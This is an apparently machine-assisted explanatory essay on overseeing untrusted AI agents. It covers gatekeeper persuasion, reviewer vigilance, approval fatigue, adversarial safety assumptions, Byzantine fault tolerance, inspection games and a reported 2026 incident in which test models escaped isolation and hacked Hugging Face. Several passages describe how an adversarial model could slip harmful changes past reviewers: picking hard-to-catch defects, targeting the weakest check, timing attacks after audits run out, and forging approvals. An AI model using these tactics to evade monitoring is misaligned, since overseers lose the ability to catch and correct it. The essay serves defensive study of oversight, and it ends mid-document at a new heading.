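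A gatekeeper deciding about release is much like the participants who never saw the answers, because she cannot learn whether release is safe until she allows it. She could check the AI's advice on smaller matters, but this would expose only an AI that gave bad advice before asking for release. An AI that gave good advice until then would earn her trust, just as the xz attackers earned trust by contributing useful improvements. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a good record increased trust in AI advisers more than in human ones.

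### From a change of opinion to a change of decision

These experiments measured what participants believed, chose or gave away, and did not test how well a prior commitment holds. A gatekeeper who has ruled out release in advance might come to view it more favorably during a conversation and still say no. The participants were not guarding anything and had not promised to refuse, and nobody would hold them responsible for changing their minds. Many of them were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, or deciding whether to give a small sum to charity.

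An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to how often someone reverses a decision. Suppose a gatekeeper's support for release starts at 5 on the 100-point scale. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone in her position moves to 18 and would still refuse. It could also mean that about one in seven moves to 100 and would approve release, while the rest don't move at all.

Hackenburg and colleagues report one result that comes closer to a reversal. Among participants who at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group. But participants who opposed a policy only mildly didn't have far to move, and none of them had a rule to stand firm.

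In other ways the experiments may understate the danger. The AI talked with a stranger for about 15 minutes, and it was told to change opinions by providing information. A confined AI might talk to the same gatekeeper for months, find out what worries her and offer her something she wants.

An attacker may also need to persuade only one susceptible person among many. Suppose that each of the payments company's five reviewers has a 2% chance of giving in to a determined attempt. If the chances are independent and any one reviewer can approve the action, the model's chance of success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 50 reviewers it would be about 64%. But failed attempts are risky for the model, because a reviewer who refuses can report the attempt, and the company could then stop the model before it reached a more susceptible colleague.

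The company could also require two reviewers to approve the action. If the model had to persuade two particular reviewers, and its chances of persuading each were independent, it would succeed only 0.04% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since an argument that convinces one reviewer may well convince a colleague with the same training.

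## What human reviewers miss when nobody persuades them

A reviewer who never gives in to an argument can still approve a harmful action if she doesn't recognise it as harmful. On most days at the payments company, nobody presses her to approve anything. She reads each software update and approves it if she sees nothing wrong, so a harmful update can get through without anyone persuading her.

The reviewer's job at this stage is much like a radiologist's search for tumours or an airport officer's search for knives. Three numbers describe such a search. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that she flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that she flags. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful.

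### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of her flags will be correct.

In general, if the hit rate is h, the false-alarm rate is f and the base rate is b, the share of alarms that are real is:

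hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The share of real alarms is low because there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many false alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same reviewer would raise 900 real alarms and 180 false ones, and 83% of her alarms would be real. When harm is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share much more than catching more of the harmful actions does. Catching all ten harmful actions would raise it only to about 5%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to about 31%.

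The company's five reviewers, making a hundred checks a day between them, would need 100 working days to check 10,000 actions. They would raise about two flags a day, with a real one roughly every eleven days. Whoever investigates the flags will learn that nearly all of them are false alarms. If she dismissed all 209 without looking, she would be right about 96% of the time but would stop no harm.

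The reviewers might also respond to the false alarms by flagging an action only when they feel surer. Suppose this lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the hit rate to 60%. False alarms would fall from 200 to 50, but four harmful actions would get through instead of one.

The example also treats the reviewer's 90% hit rate as fixed. In practice, it depends on how long she has been watching and how often she finds anything.

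### Watching a system that usually works

The idea that people make poor monitors is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants in which a computer runs the process while a human operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. She concluded from Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

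Bainbridge also thought that monitoring could be an "impossible task" because companies install a computer to make certain decisions better than a person can, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time, so she can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. A reviewer at the payments company is in much the same position when she has twenty minutes to check an update to software she has never worked on.

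Operators may also lose the skills they would need in an emergency. Physical skills fade without practice, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The payments company may be in the same position if its staff learned to write payment software before the agent took over that work.

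Bainbridge made an argument about industrial control, with examples from aircraft, and did not run an experiment of her own. The half-hour limit may not carry over to every kind of review. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, people in vigilance experiments watch for signals that appear briefly, while people who screen medical images can study each one until they choose to move on. Watching an agent work in real time is more like a vigilance experiment, while reading a finished software update is more like screening images. The reader of an update can always look again, but people also miss rare things that stay in plain view.

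### Missing rare targets

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) studied this with an artificial version of baggage screening. Participants searched for tools in overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. When the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the share of tools that participants missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Wolfe and others have since found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, so professional experience does not remove it.

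Many real searches involve targets that appear far less than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these ultra-rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so detection fell by about the same amount each time an item became ten times rarer.

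With a hit rate of 27%, the reviewer in the earlier example would catch about three of the ten harmful actions instead of nine. However, the frequencies in the game are for each particular item, not for illegal items as a whole. The payments company's reviewer may catch even fewer, because harmful actions can take many forms, such as a leak of customer records or a wrong refund, and each form is rarer than harmful actions as a whole.

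Researchers have proposed several causes. People who seldom find a target stop searching sooner, so they don't look everywhere it might be. When they do look straight at a rare target, they are more likely to take it for something harmless. In some experiments, people also got so used to answering "absent" that they pressed the key before they finished thinking.

A recent experiment suggests that much of the problem is that people's minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among letter Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the participant had just been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for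 most of the difference between rare and common targets. Participants reported their own lapses, and the researchers ran the study online, so it needs repeating with professionals. If the result holds, reviewers who miss something may often have the skill to see it but be thinking about something else.

### People checking a coding agent

Checking software is much harder than looking for a T, because the reviewer has to work out what the code does and what it should do. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on something closer to the reviewers' job. The participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated themselves intermediate Python programmers. Each completed six short tasks in which an AI agent wrote a piece of code and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over.

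The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed an automatic check and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the check. In one of these, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but its code ignored the refunds, a defect that would particularly worry the payments company. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

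Participants easily handled the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, while only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in the same room. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

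Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the code. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect. A manager who asked reviewers how sure they were would therefore learn very little about which updates were safe.

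Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. Many participants reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five cases, they ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't understand the result. A log showing that a reviewer opened the file, ran tests and asked questions would not show whether she had tested anything that mattered.

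Skill helped, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and about 17% for beginners. The advanced and beginner groups had only six or seven people each. Participants who fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, while those who missed it took 5.8. This doesn't prove that extra time improves detection, because finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

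Seeing the agent fail may have made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The experiment probably understates how well real reviewers would do in some ways and overstates it in others. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to deserve much effort. A professional responsible for customers' money would presumably try harder. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third a visible failure, and the research on rare targets suggests that people would do worse if only one update in a thousand were harmful.

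### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is one likely reason people accept code that merely looks finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish it from anchoring, in which people agree with a machine more readily because they saw its answer before forming their own. Reviewers of an agent's work are exposed to both, because the agent has usually finished before they look and they start from its answer and its case for that answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

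The reviewer expects the work to be fine and hasn't examined that expectation. The agent's record of good work keeps strengthening it, without the agent having to argue.

Frequent requests for permission can make matters worse. Many agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. If one request in a thousand deserves a refusal and a user receives 50 a day, she will see a bad one about once every 20 working days. Long before then, she may have learned to click "approve" without reading, which the industry calls approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity both described it as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, and warned that the prompts no longer protect anyone once users approve them out of habit. Microsoft argued in its response that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

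These companies know their products well, but they also have a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less often. They describe a pattern but don't establish how many bad actions users approve because of it. Anthropic's measurements of agents in everyday use also give mixed evidence of "fatigue". Experienced users let more actions through automatically, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have switched from reading every request to watching for signs of trouble, which could be a sensible use of attention if the signs are visible.

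Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who hand over a task get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, that training can reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careless approval more likely.

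The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research, and they describe some of the evidence on declining skills as early. They infer the risk of a feedback loop from how developers train these systems. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often used agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. That result does not support a gradual loss of skill, but with only 36 participants it cannot rule one out.

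### Remedies, tested and untested

Supporters of human review can reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs. Airlines and hospitals do not leave an untrained person alone at a screen for eight hours. Perhaps better training, regular rotation and clearer displays would raise reviewers' hit rates to an acceptable level.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend many such changes. A reviewer could record her own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related actions together instead of one by one. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI to keep their skills. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for speed. Mitchell and colleagues drew these ideas from research on automation and human–computer interaction, and did not test them on people overseeing agents. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test a remedy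 either.

Researchers have tested several remedies for missing rare targets, mostly in visual searches, and many have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review these attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, nor did showing them half of each display at a time. Recording them on video improved detection in general but left rare targets at the same disadvantage. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that using eye tracking to show people where they had not yet looked didn't help, though it had seemed especially promising because many misses come from incomplete searches. Having two people search gave mixed results.

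Rewards have done somewhat better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. How often a target appeared still had more influence than the size of its reward.

The most promising remedy is to plant targets so that they are less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one worked. The researchers inserted bursts of searches in which targets were common and told participants whether they had answered correctly. Participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

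Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and pointed it out after each answer. Both this method and the bursts improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

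Planting errors would be harder at the payments company. In a later experiment, Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os and varied how often each appeared among the planted targets. Planting mostly helped people find the letter that was planted more often. Earlier work with guns and knives suggests that planted targets needn't match the real ones exactly, but they probably have to share features with them. The company would therefore have to know roughly what a harmful update would look like. In Becker's first experiment, a sixth of the displays in the blocks with planted targets were planted. At that rate, planted errors would take up about 17 of the team's hundred daily checks, leaving fewer for real updates.

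Planted cases do not always beat simpler arrangements, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding them to breast screening gave no better hit rate (sensitivity) than having two people screen each case. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the rate at which a computer appears to fail, because operators would stop trusting it. Distrust does less damage when the company has no evidence that the model is safe, but it could still lead reviewers to flag more harmless updates, and false alarms were already the main burden in the earlier example.

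The evidence for training is less direct. Participants in the coding experiment saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They more often recognised what their checks revealed, although they checked no more often than before. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from familiarity with the tasks. When participants were wrong, they were still almost as confident as before.

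Bainbridge recommended that plant operators practise regularly on simulators, but she noted that trainers cannot simulate faults nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general strategies for dealing with the unfamiliar. Reviewers may likewise learn to recognise past defects and still miss a new kind.

The findings by Dewis and colleagues give some reason to hope that rotation and breaks would help. If people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, a change of task might bring their attention back. But the researchers measured mind wandering without trying to reduce it, and a well-rested reviewer could still run the wrong test.

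Better displays can help when they make a silent defect visible. Participants in the coding experiment dealt easily with defects that came with a failed check and an explanation. But someone had to write a check that could detect the defect, and software can then run that check on every update without waiting for a reviewer. Bainbridge made the same point about displays that show operators the correct values for a process. If the computer can work out those values, it can also monitor the process and sound the alarm. Someone must then notice when the alarm stops working, and if it rarely fails, that person is again watching for something that almost never happens.

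## Assuming that the model is an adversary

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed some silent defects far more often than others. If a model had seen those results and were trying to get a harmful change past the same people, it would copy the defect that only one participant in 12 fixed. The relevant fix rate would then be about 8% instead of the overall 39%.

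Average figures for human review are therefore a poor guide to how reviewers would do against a model that chooses when and how to attack. To address this problem, a company can assume that the model is an adversary. It then asks whether its safeguards would stop any model up to a stated level of ability from causing serious harm, even if the model were trying to.

### What the assumption commits a company to

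This standard is conditional, so a company can apply it without believing that its model is hostile, or even probably hostile. Its engineers may put the chance of hostility at one in a thousand and still want the safeguards to meet the standard, because the model's good behaviour so far doesn't rule hostility out.

Assuming that the model is an adversary also means assuming limits on its abilities. Every safeguard would fail against an adversary that could do anything, so a company would learn nothing by evaluating its safeguards against one. A payments company might assume that its model writes code as well as its best engineer and has read every internal document, but cannot alter records on a computer it has no connection to. The right level of ability is hard to choose for models more capable than their testers. But once the company has written a level down, it knows what its safeguards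 should withstand and that it must reassess them when it buys a more capable model.

The company needs to be able to claim that its safeguards would hold if a hostile model were in place of a harmless one. This is a stronger claim than "if the model is hostile, the safeguards hold," which is true in elementary logic whenever the model is harmless, however flimsy the safeguards are. Years of trouble-free use do little to support the stronger claim if the model was harmless all along.

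### The enemy knows the system

Cryptographers have reasoned this way since the 19th century, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Users can easily change the key, which is a short secret, but not the cipher's design, which many people have to know and any of them could reveal. The American mathematician Claude Shannon restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, heard from a former official at the US National Security Agency that one office there assumed serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

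Cipher designers assume that the enemy knows the system, though most enemies don't. They assume this because leaks usually go unnoticed, so a cipher that depends on a secret design may stop working without its users knowing. Similarly, a company with an untrusted model may get no warning if the model starts working against it.

At the payments company, reviewers who mainly opened large refunds and changes to the login code would catch plenty of ordinary mistakes, but a model that knew this habit could easily avoid review. Suppose instead that a separate computer, which the model cannot reach, picks a hundred finished tasks at random. The model can know the whole procedure and still not know which tasks the reviewers will open, because the random draw acts as the key. Any single harmful task still has only a 1% chance of review, but the model can't lower that chance by studying the reviewers.

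Cryptographers also specify what their assumed attacker can do. The attacker may only be able to intercept encrypted messages, or may also be able to choose messages, have them encrypted, and study the results. A cipher that withstands the second kind of attacker is safer than one that withstands only the first.

They specify computing power too. Shannon proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, is secure even against an enemy with unlimited computing power. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. An enemy who tries every possible key recovers every possible message of that length and can't tell which is the real one. Most everyday ciphers give a weaker guarantee, which relies on the amount of work needed to break them. With a 128-bit key, a computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years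 to try them all. Both guarantees assume that the enemy can't get the key some other way, such as by photographing it on someone's desk.

### Accidents and attacks

A defence that catches most accidental defects can still fail against an attacker, who looks for its weakest point. Suppose the payments company's automatic tests catch every defect in nine of its ten kinds of software update and none in the tenth. If accidental defects are equally common in all ten kinds, the tests catch 90% of them. But a model that knows about the gap puts its harmful code in the tenth kind of update, where the tests don't catch it.

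In general, let qᵢ be the share of accidental defects that fall in category i, and mᵢ the chance of missing a defect there. The chance of missing an accidental defect is the weighted average:

q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ

An attacker who knows the defences and can choose freely instead has a chance of success equal to the largest of the mᵢ. The company can improve the average by strengthening the checks it uses most often, but the attacker's chance won't change until it fixes the weakest check.

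A clean track record is also weaker evidence of safety when the model is an adversary. If 10,000 similar and independent tasks have run without an accident, the true accident rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. The same record doesn't support a similar estimate for an attacker who can wait, as the xz attackers did for more than two years.

The worst case can be too pessimistic. A real attacker may not know where the gap is, and may reveal itself while looking for it. The true chance of a miss then lies between the average and the maximum, but the company usually can't say where because it doesn't know what information the model has.

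### Traitors among the generals

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how much more it takes to cope with participants that lie than with ones that break down. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined an army camped around an enemy city. A commanding general orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, and all of them can communicate only by messenger. Some of them, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

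"The Byzantine Generals Problem" is about unreliable computers. A faulty component can send different readings to different parts of a system. To guarantee that the system copes with any fault, its designers treat the component as a traitor that may send anything, without supposing that it has motives. Lamport later explained that he used a story about generals because the dining philosophers problem, also told as a story, had received more attention than he thought it deserved.

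If messages are unsigned, a traitor can misreport what someone else told him, and three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered an attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must then attack.
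- The commander is a traitor who sent the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 can't tell these two cases apart, so he has to attack in both. But if the commander is the traitor, he has ordered Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and by the same reasoning Lieutenant 2 must retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. So one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

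Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the true order twice, from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, and at most one false order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and report their orders honestly, so they all have the same three orders and make the same decision, retreating if there is no majority.

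Lamport and colleagues prove that tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals when messages are unsigned. If 3f generals were enough, three generals could each play the roles of f of them, and one traitor among the three would control only f roles. The method would then work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible.

Participants that merely stop are easier to deal with. A computer may stop halfway through sending an order, so that only some of the others receive it. But everything it sent is true, so the others only have to pass on what they heard. If up to f participants may stop and the rest can tell which ones have, f + 1 participants are enough, because at least one will still be working. On many real networks a stopped computer looks the same as a slow one, so engineers typically use 2f + 1 to keep a majority working.

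| What faulty participants do | Participants for f faults | For 1 fault | For 3 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, and the others can tell | f + 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Stop, but may only seem slow | 2f + 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Lie in unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 | 10 |

If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. A traitorous lieutenant can still withhold an order, but he can't invent one. If a commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants will discover this when they compare them.

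The payments company could apply the same idea. Suppose a risky change needs approval from a security reviewer and a finance reviewer, and the agent carries messages between them. It could tell each that the other had already agreed. To stop the agent from inventing an approval, the company could have each reviewer record her decision in a system that the agent cannot write to. This would be cheaper than adding more reviewers.

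The 3f + 1 figure applies to participants who must agree among themselves, with no trusted person to collect the votes, so it is not a guide to how many AI monitors to use. The guarantee also fails if there are more than f traitors, which could easily happen if the participants are copies of one model.

### What alignment and security each contribute

A simple formula shows how much the adversarial case matters. Let p be the chance that the model is working against its overseers, and let h be the chance of serious harm over, say, a year of use. The value of h depends on whether the model is adversarial:

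total risk = p × h(adversarial) + (1 − p) × h(not adversarial)

Suppose the payments company puts p at 5%. It thinks an adversarial model would have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and any other model a 0.1% chance. The total chance of serious harm is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the adversarial case, even though the company thinks that case is unlikely.

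Alignment work lowers p, while security work lowers h(adversarial) by making an attempt at harm more likely to fail. With these invented figures, halving either one has almost the same effect:

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.10% |
| Alignment halves p, to 2.5% | 0.60% |
| Security halves h(adversarial), to 10% | 0.60% |
| Both | 0.35% |
| Better reliability halves h(not adversarial), to 0.05% | 1.05% |

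Security also helps when people disagree about p. Suppose one engineer puts p at 0.1% and another at 50%. If h(adversarial) is 20%, the first would estimate the total risk at 0.12% and the second at about 10%, and they would probably disagree about whether to use the model at all. If better safeguards cut h(adversarial) to 1%, their estimates would fall to 0.10% and 0.55%, and the total could not exceed 1% whatever p was. A company that holds its safeguards to the adversarial standard is trying to establish such a limit, so that its safety doesn't depend on agreement about the model's character.

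Critics can use the same formula to argue against heavy spending on security. With the original values of h, the adversarial case contributes more than ordinary failures only if p is above about 0.5%. Someone confident that p is far lower has a good reason to work on ordinary reliability first. That argument is weaker if an adversarial model would do worse damage than an accident, since the formula counts every serious harm equally. It also requires confidence about p, which is hard to justify when models can recognise tests.

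The formula also treats p and h as separate, but they may not be. If penalties for evading oversight teach a model to evade the monitoring, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned, the training might appear to lower p while it actually raises h(adversarial).

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how, in July 2026, AI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports Hugging Face's early account that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The models did not need anyone's permission to break in, so a gatekeeper who refused every request would not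 have stopped them.

People soon disagreed about whether the models had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that they had not, because the agent was given a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and did not imply that the model had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

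Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post written before the fuller reports came out in August, argues that people should not be reassured when an agent is only pursuing its task. Researchers who worry about misalignment have long used the example of an AI that destroys the world because it was told to make as many paperclips as possible. On this view, a model trained to succeed at tasks may come to treat rules and other people's property as obstacles, even if it hates no one.

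OpenAI's own description changed in a similar direction. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

A model's intent makes no difference to whether the safeguards worked. Suppose the payments company tells its agent to close every merchant dispute within a day, and the agent switches off the rule that sends difficult disputes to a person. Those disputes no longer reach a person, whether the agent was pursuing its target or trying to ruin the company. The company should count a model as adversarial in the formula if it acts to defeat safeguards, whatever the reason. If it counted only models with malicious goals, it would class the Hugging Face models as harmless, and it had assumed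 that harmless models were very unlikely to cause serious harm.

But intent does help predict what a model will do next. An agent that breaks rules only to finish a task may behave well on tasks it can finish honestly, and may stop once it has the answer. An agent working against its overseers would have reason to behave well until it had a better opportunity, and to hide what it had done. The remedies also differ. The company might correct a task-driven agent by setting achievable targets and rewarding it for reporting failure, but this would do little about a model with hostile aims.

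The incident is weak evidence of how often models behave like this in ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and the task was about hacking. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that the test environment appeared neither well isolated nor well monitored, which suggests better security could have helped. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers will have to lower p as well as h(adversarial).

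### Companies that treat agents as insiders

Some large companies had begun to adopt parts of this stance before the incident. In November 2025 Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, described what he called "Agentic Zero Trust" in the company's *Beware of double agents*. "Zero trust" is a security industry term for making every person and device prove who they are before getting access, even inside the company's own network. Bell applied this to AI agents, arguing that each should have an identity, an accountable owner and no more access than its role requires. He also argued that a company should not run an agent it cannot monitor.

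Bell was mainly worried about outsiders. An agent with broad access may read an email containing hidden instructions and carry them out, because it can't reliably tell an instruction from the material it is working on. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". The limits on access would also restrain an agent that turned against the company on its own. However, Bell also wanted companies to use only agents trained to resist corruption, and he advised them to treat AI as a teammate rather than a threat. His statement therefore combines security with alignment, but it doesn't address whether the controls would hold if the alignment had failed.

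By 2026 companies were comparing agents with insiders, meaning people who already have legitimate access and could misuse it. In June Google published a framework that described AI agents as "potential insider threats" (Rowe, 2026, *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*). Microsoft's security chief, Hayete Gallot, went further in October, writing that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever made them, in a post quoted in Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*. She said this was because training models to get results often leads them to exploit loopholes, not because they are inherently malicious. She added that they may collude with other agents even if no outsider has interfered with them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the security controls should sit outside the model.

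Microsoft also sells such controls. It announced "Guardian Agents", which would watch other agents and restrict their permissions when the risk rises. In *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, the consultant Neely (2026) suggests discounting a warning from a company that profits from selling protection. He still gives the warning some weight, because companies seldom disparage products in which they have invested billions unless they believe what they say. The guardians are AI agents too, so a customer who accepts Gallot's warning has to ask what would happen if a guardian failed to report what it saw.

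## Human review as a limited budget

The payments company can carefully check only a hundred of its 10,000 daily tasks, so it must decide which to check and whether to do so before or after the agent acts. Tax authorities and arms inspectors face much the same problem, and since the early 1960s mathematicians have studied it as a game between an inspector who can't inspect everything and someone who may want to break the rules.

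### The inspection game

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version of the game. The inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

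Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain of g if the inspector misses it and a loss of s if she catches it, while keeping the rule brings neither. If she catches violations with probability a, a violator can expect to gain, on average:

(1 − a)g − as

Violating stops paying when this is zero or less, which happens when g ≤ a(g + s). If every audit finds any violation there is to find, the lowest audit rate that removes the incentive is therefore:

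a = g / (g + s)

If a violator gains g = 1 when he isn't caught and loses s = 9 when he is, the inspector needs to audit 10% of actions to deter him. If s is 0, she needs to audit all of them, because random audits of only some actions won't deter a violator who loses nothing when she catches him.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for treaties and applies the same reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In his example with made-up prices, a passenger who dodges a €3 fare saves €3 if no inspector comes. If one does, he pays a €60 fine and ends up €57 worse off than an honest passenger. Inspectors therefore need to check 3/60, or 5%, of passengers. Munich's real figures roughly met this condition, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests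 this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them.

Audits also miss some violations. If an audit finds a violation with probability d, the required audit rate rises to g / (d(g + s)). With g = 1, s = 9 and audits that find 80% of violations, the rate is 12.5% instead of 10%. At that detection rate, violating is still worthwhile if s is less than a quarter of g, even when the inspector audits everything. The payments company audits 1% of tasks, so if its reviewers find 80% of violations, a violator would have to lose 124 times as much from getting caught as it gains from getting away with it to be deterred.

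An inspector may also find it hard to keep up the required rate. If her audits deter everyone, she finds nothing and is tempted to save money by auditing less. Avenhaus shows that she can do better by announcing her policy in advance and binding herself to it. The payments company could do this by fixing the number of daily checks in a rule that a manager cannot quietly relax after a month in which the checks find nothing.

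A fixed number of checks creates a different problem if the violator can count them. Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in ten days, picks the day at random, and cannot hide the inspection from the violator. The violator can follow the rule until the inspection is over and then break it safely. He loses his chance only if she picks the last day, so he succeeds 90% of the time and she never catches him. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves more generally that if the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the violator complies while inspections remain and starts violating when they run out.

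An agent that could see reviewers opening its files could also wait until they had used up the day's hundred checks before misbehaving. The company can prevent this by choosing which tasks to check at random after the day's tasks are finished. If it needs to check tasks before they run, it can give each one the same independent chance of review, but reviewers will then have more than a hundred checks on some days and fewer on others.

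### Audits of village roads

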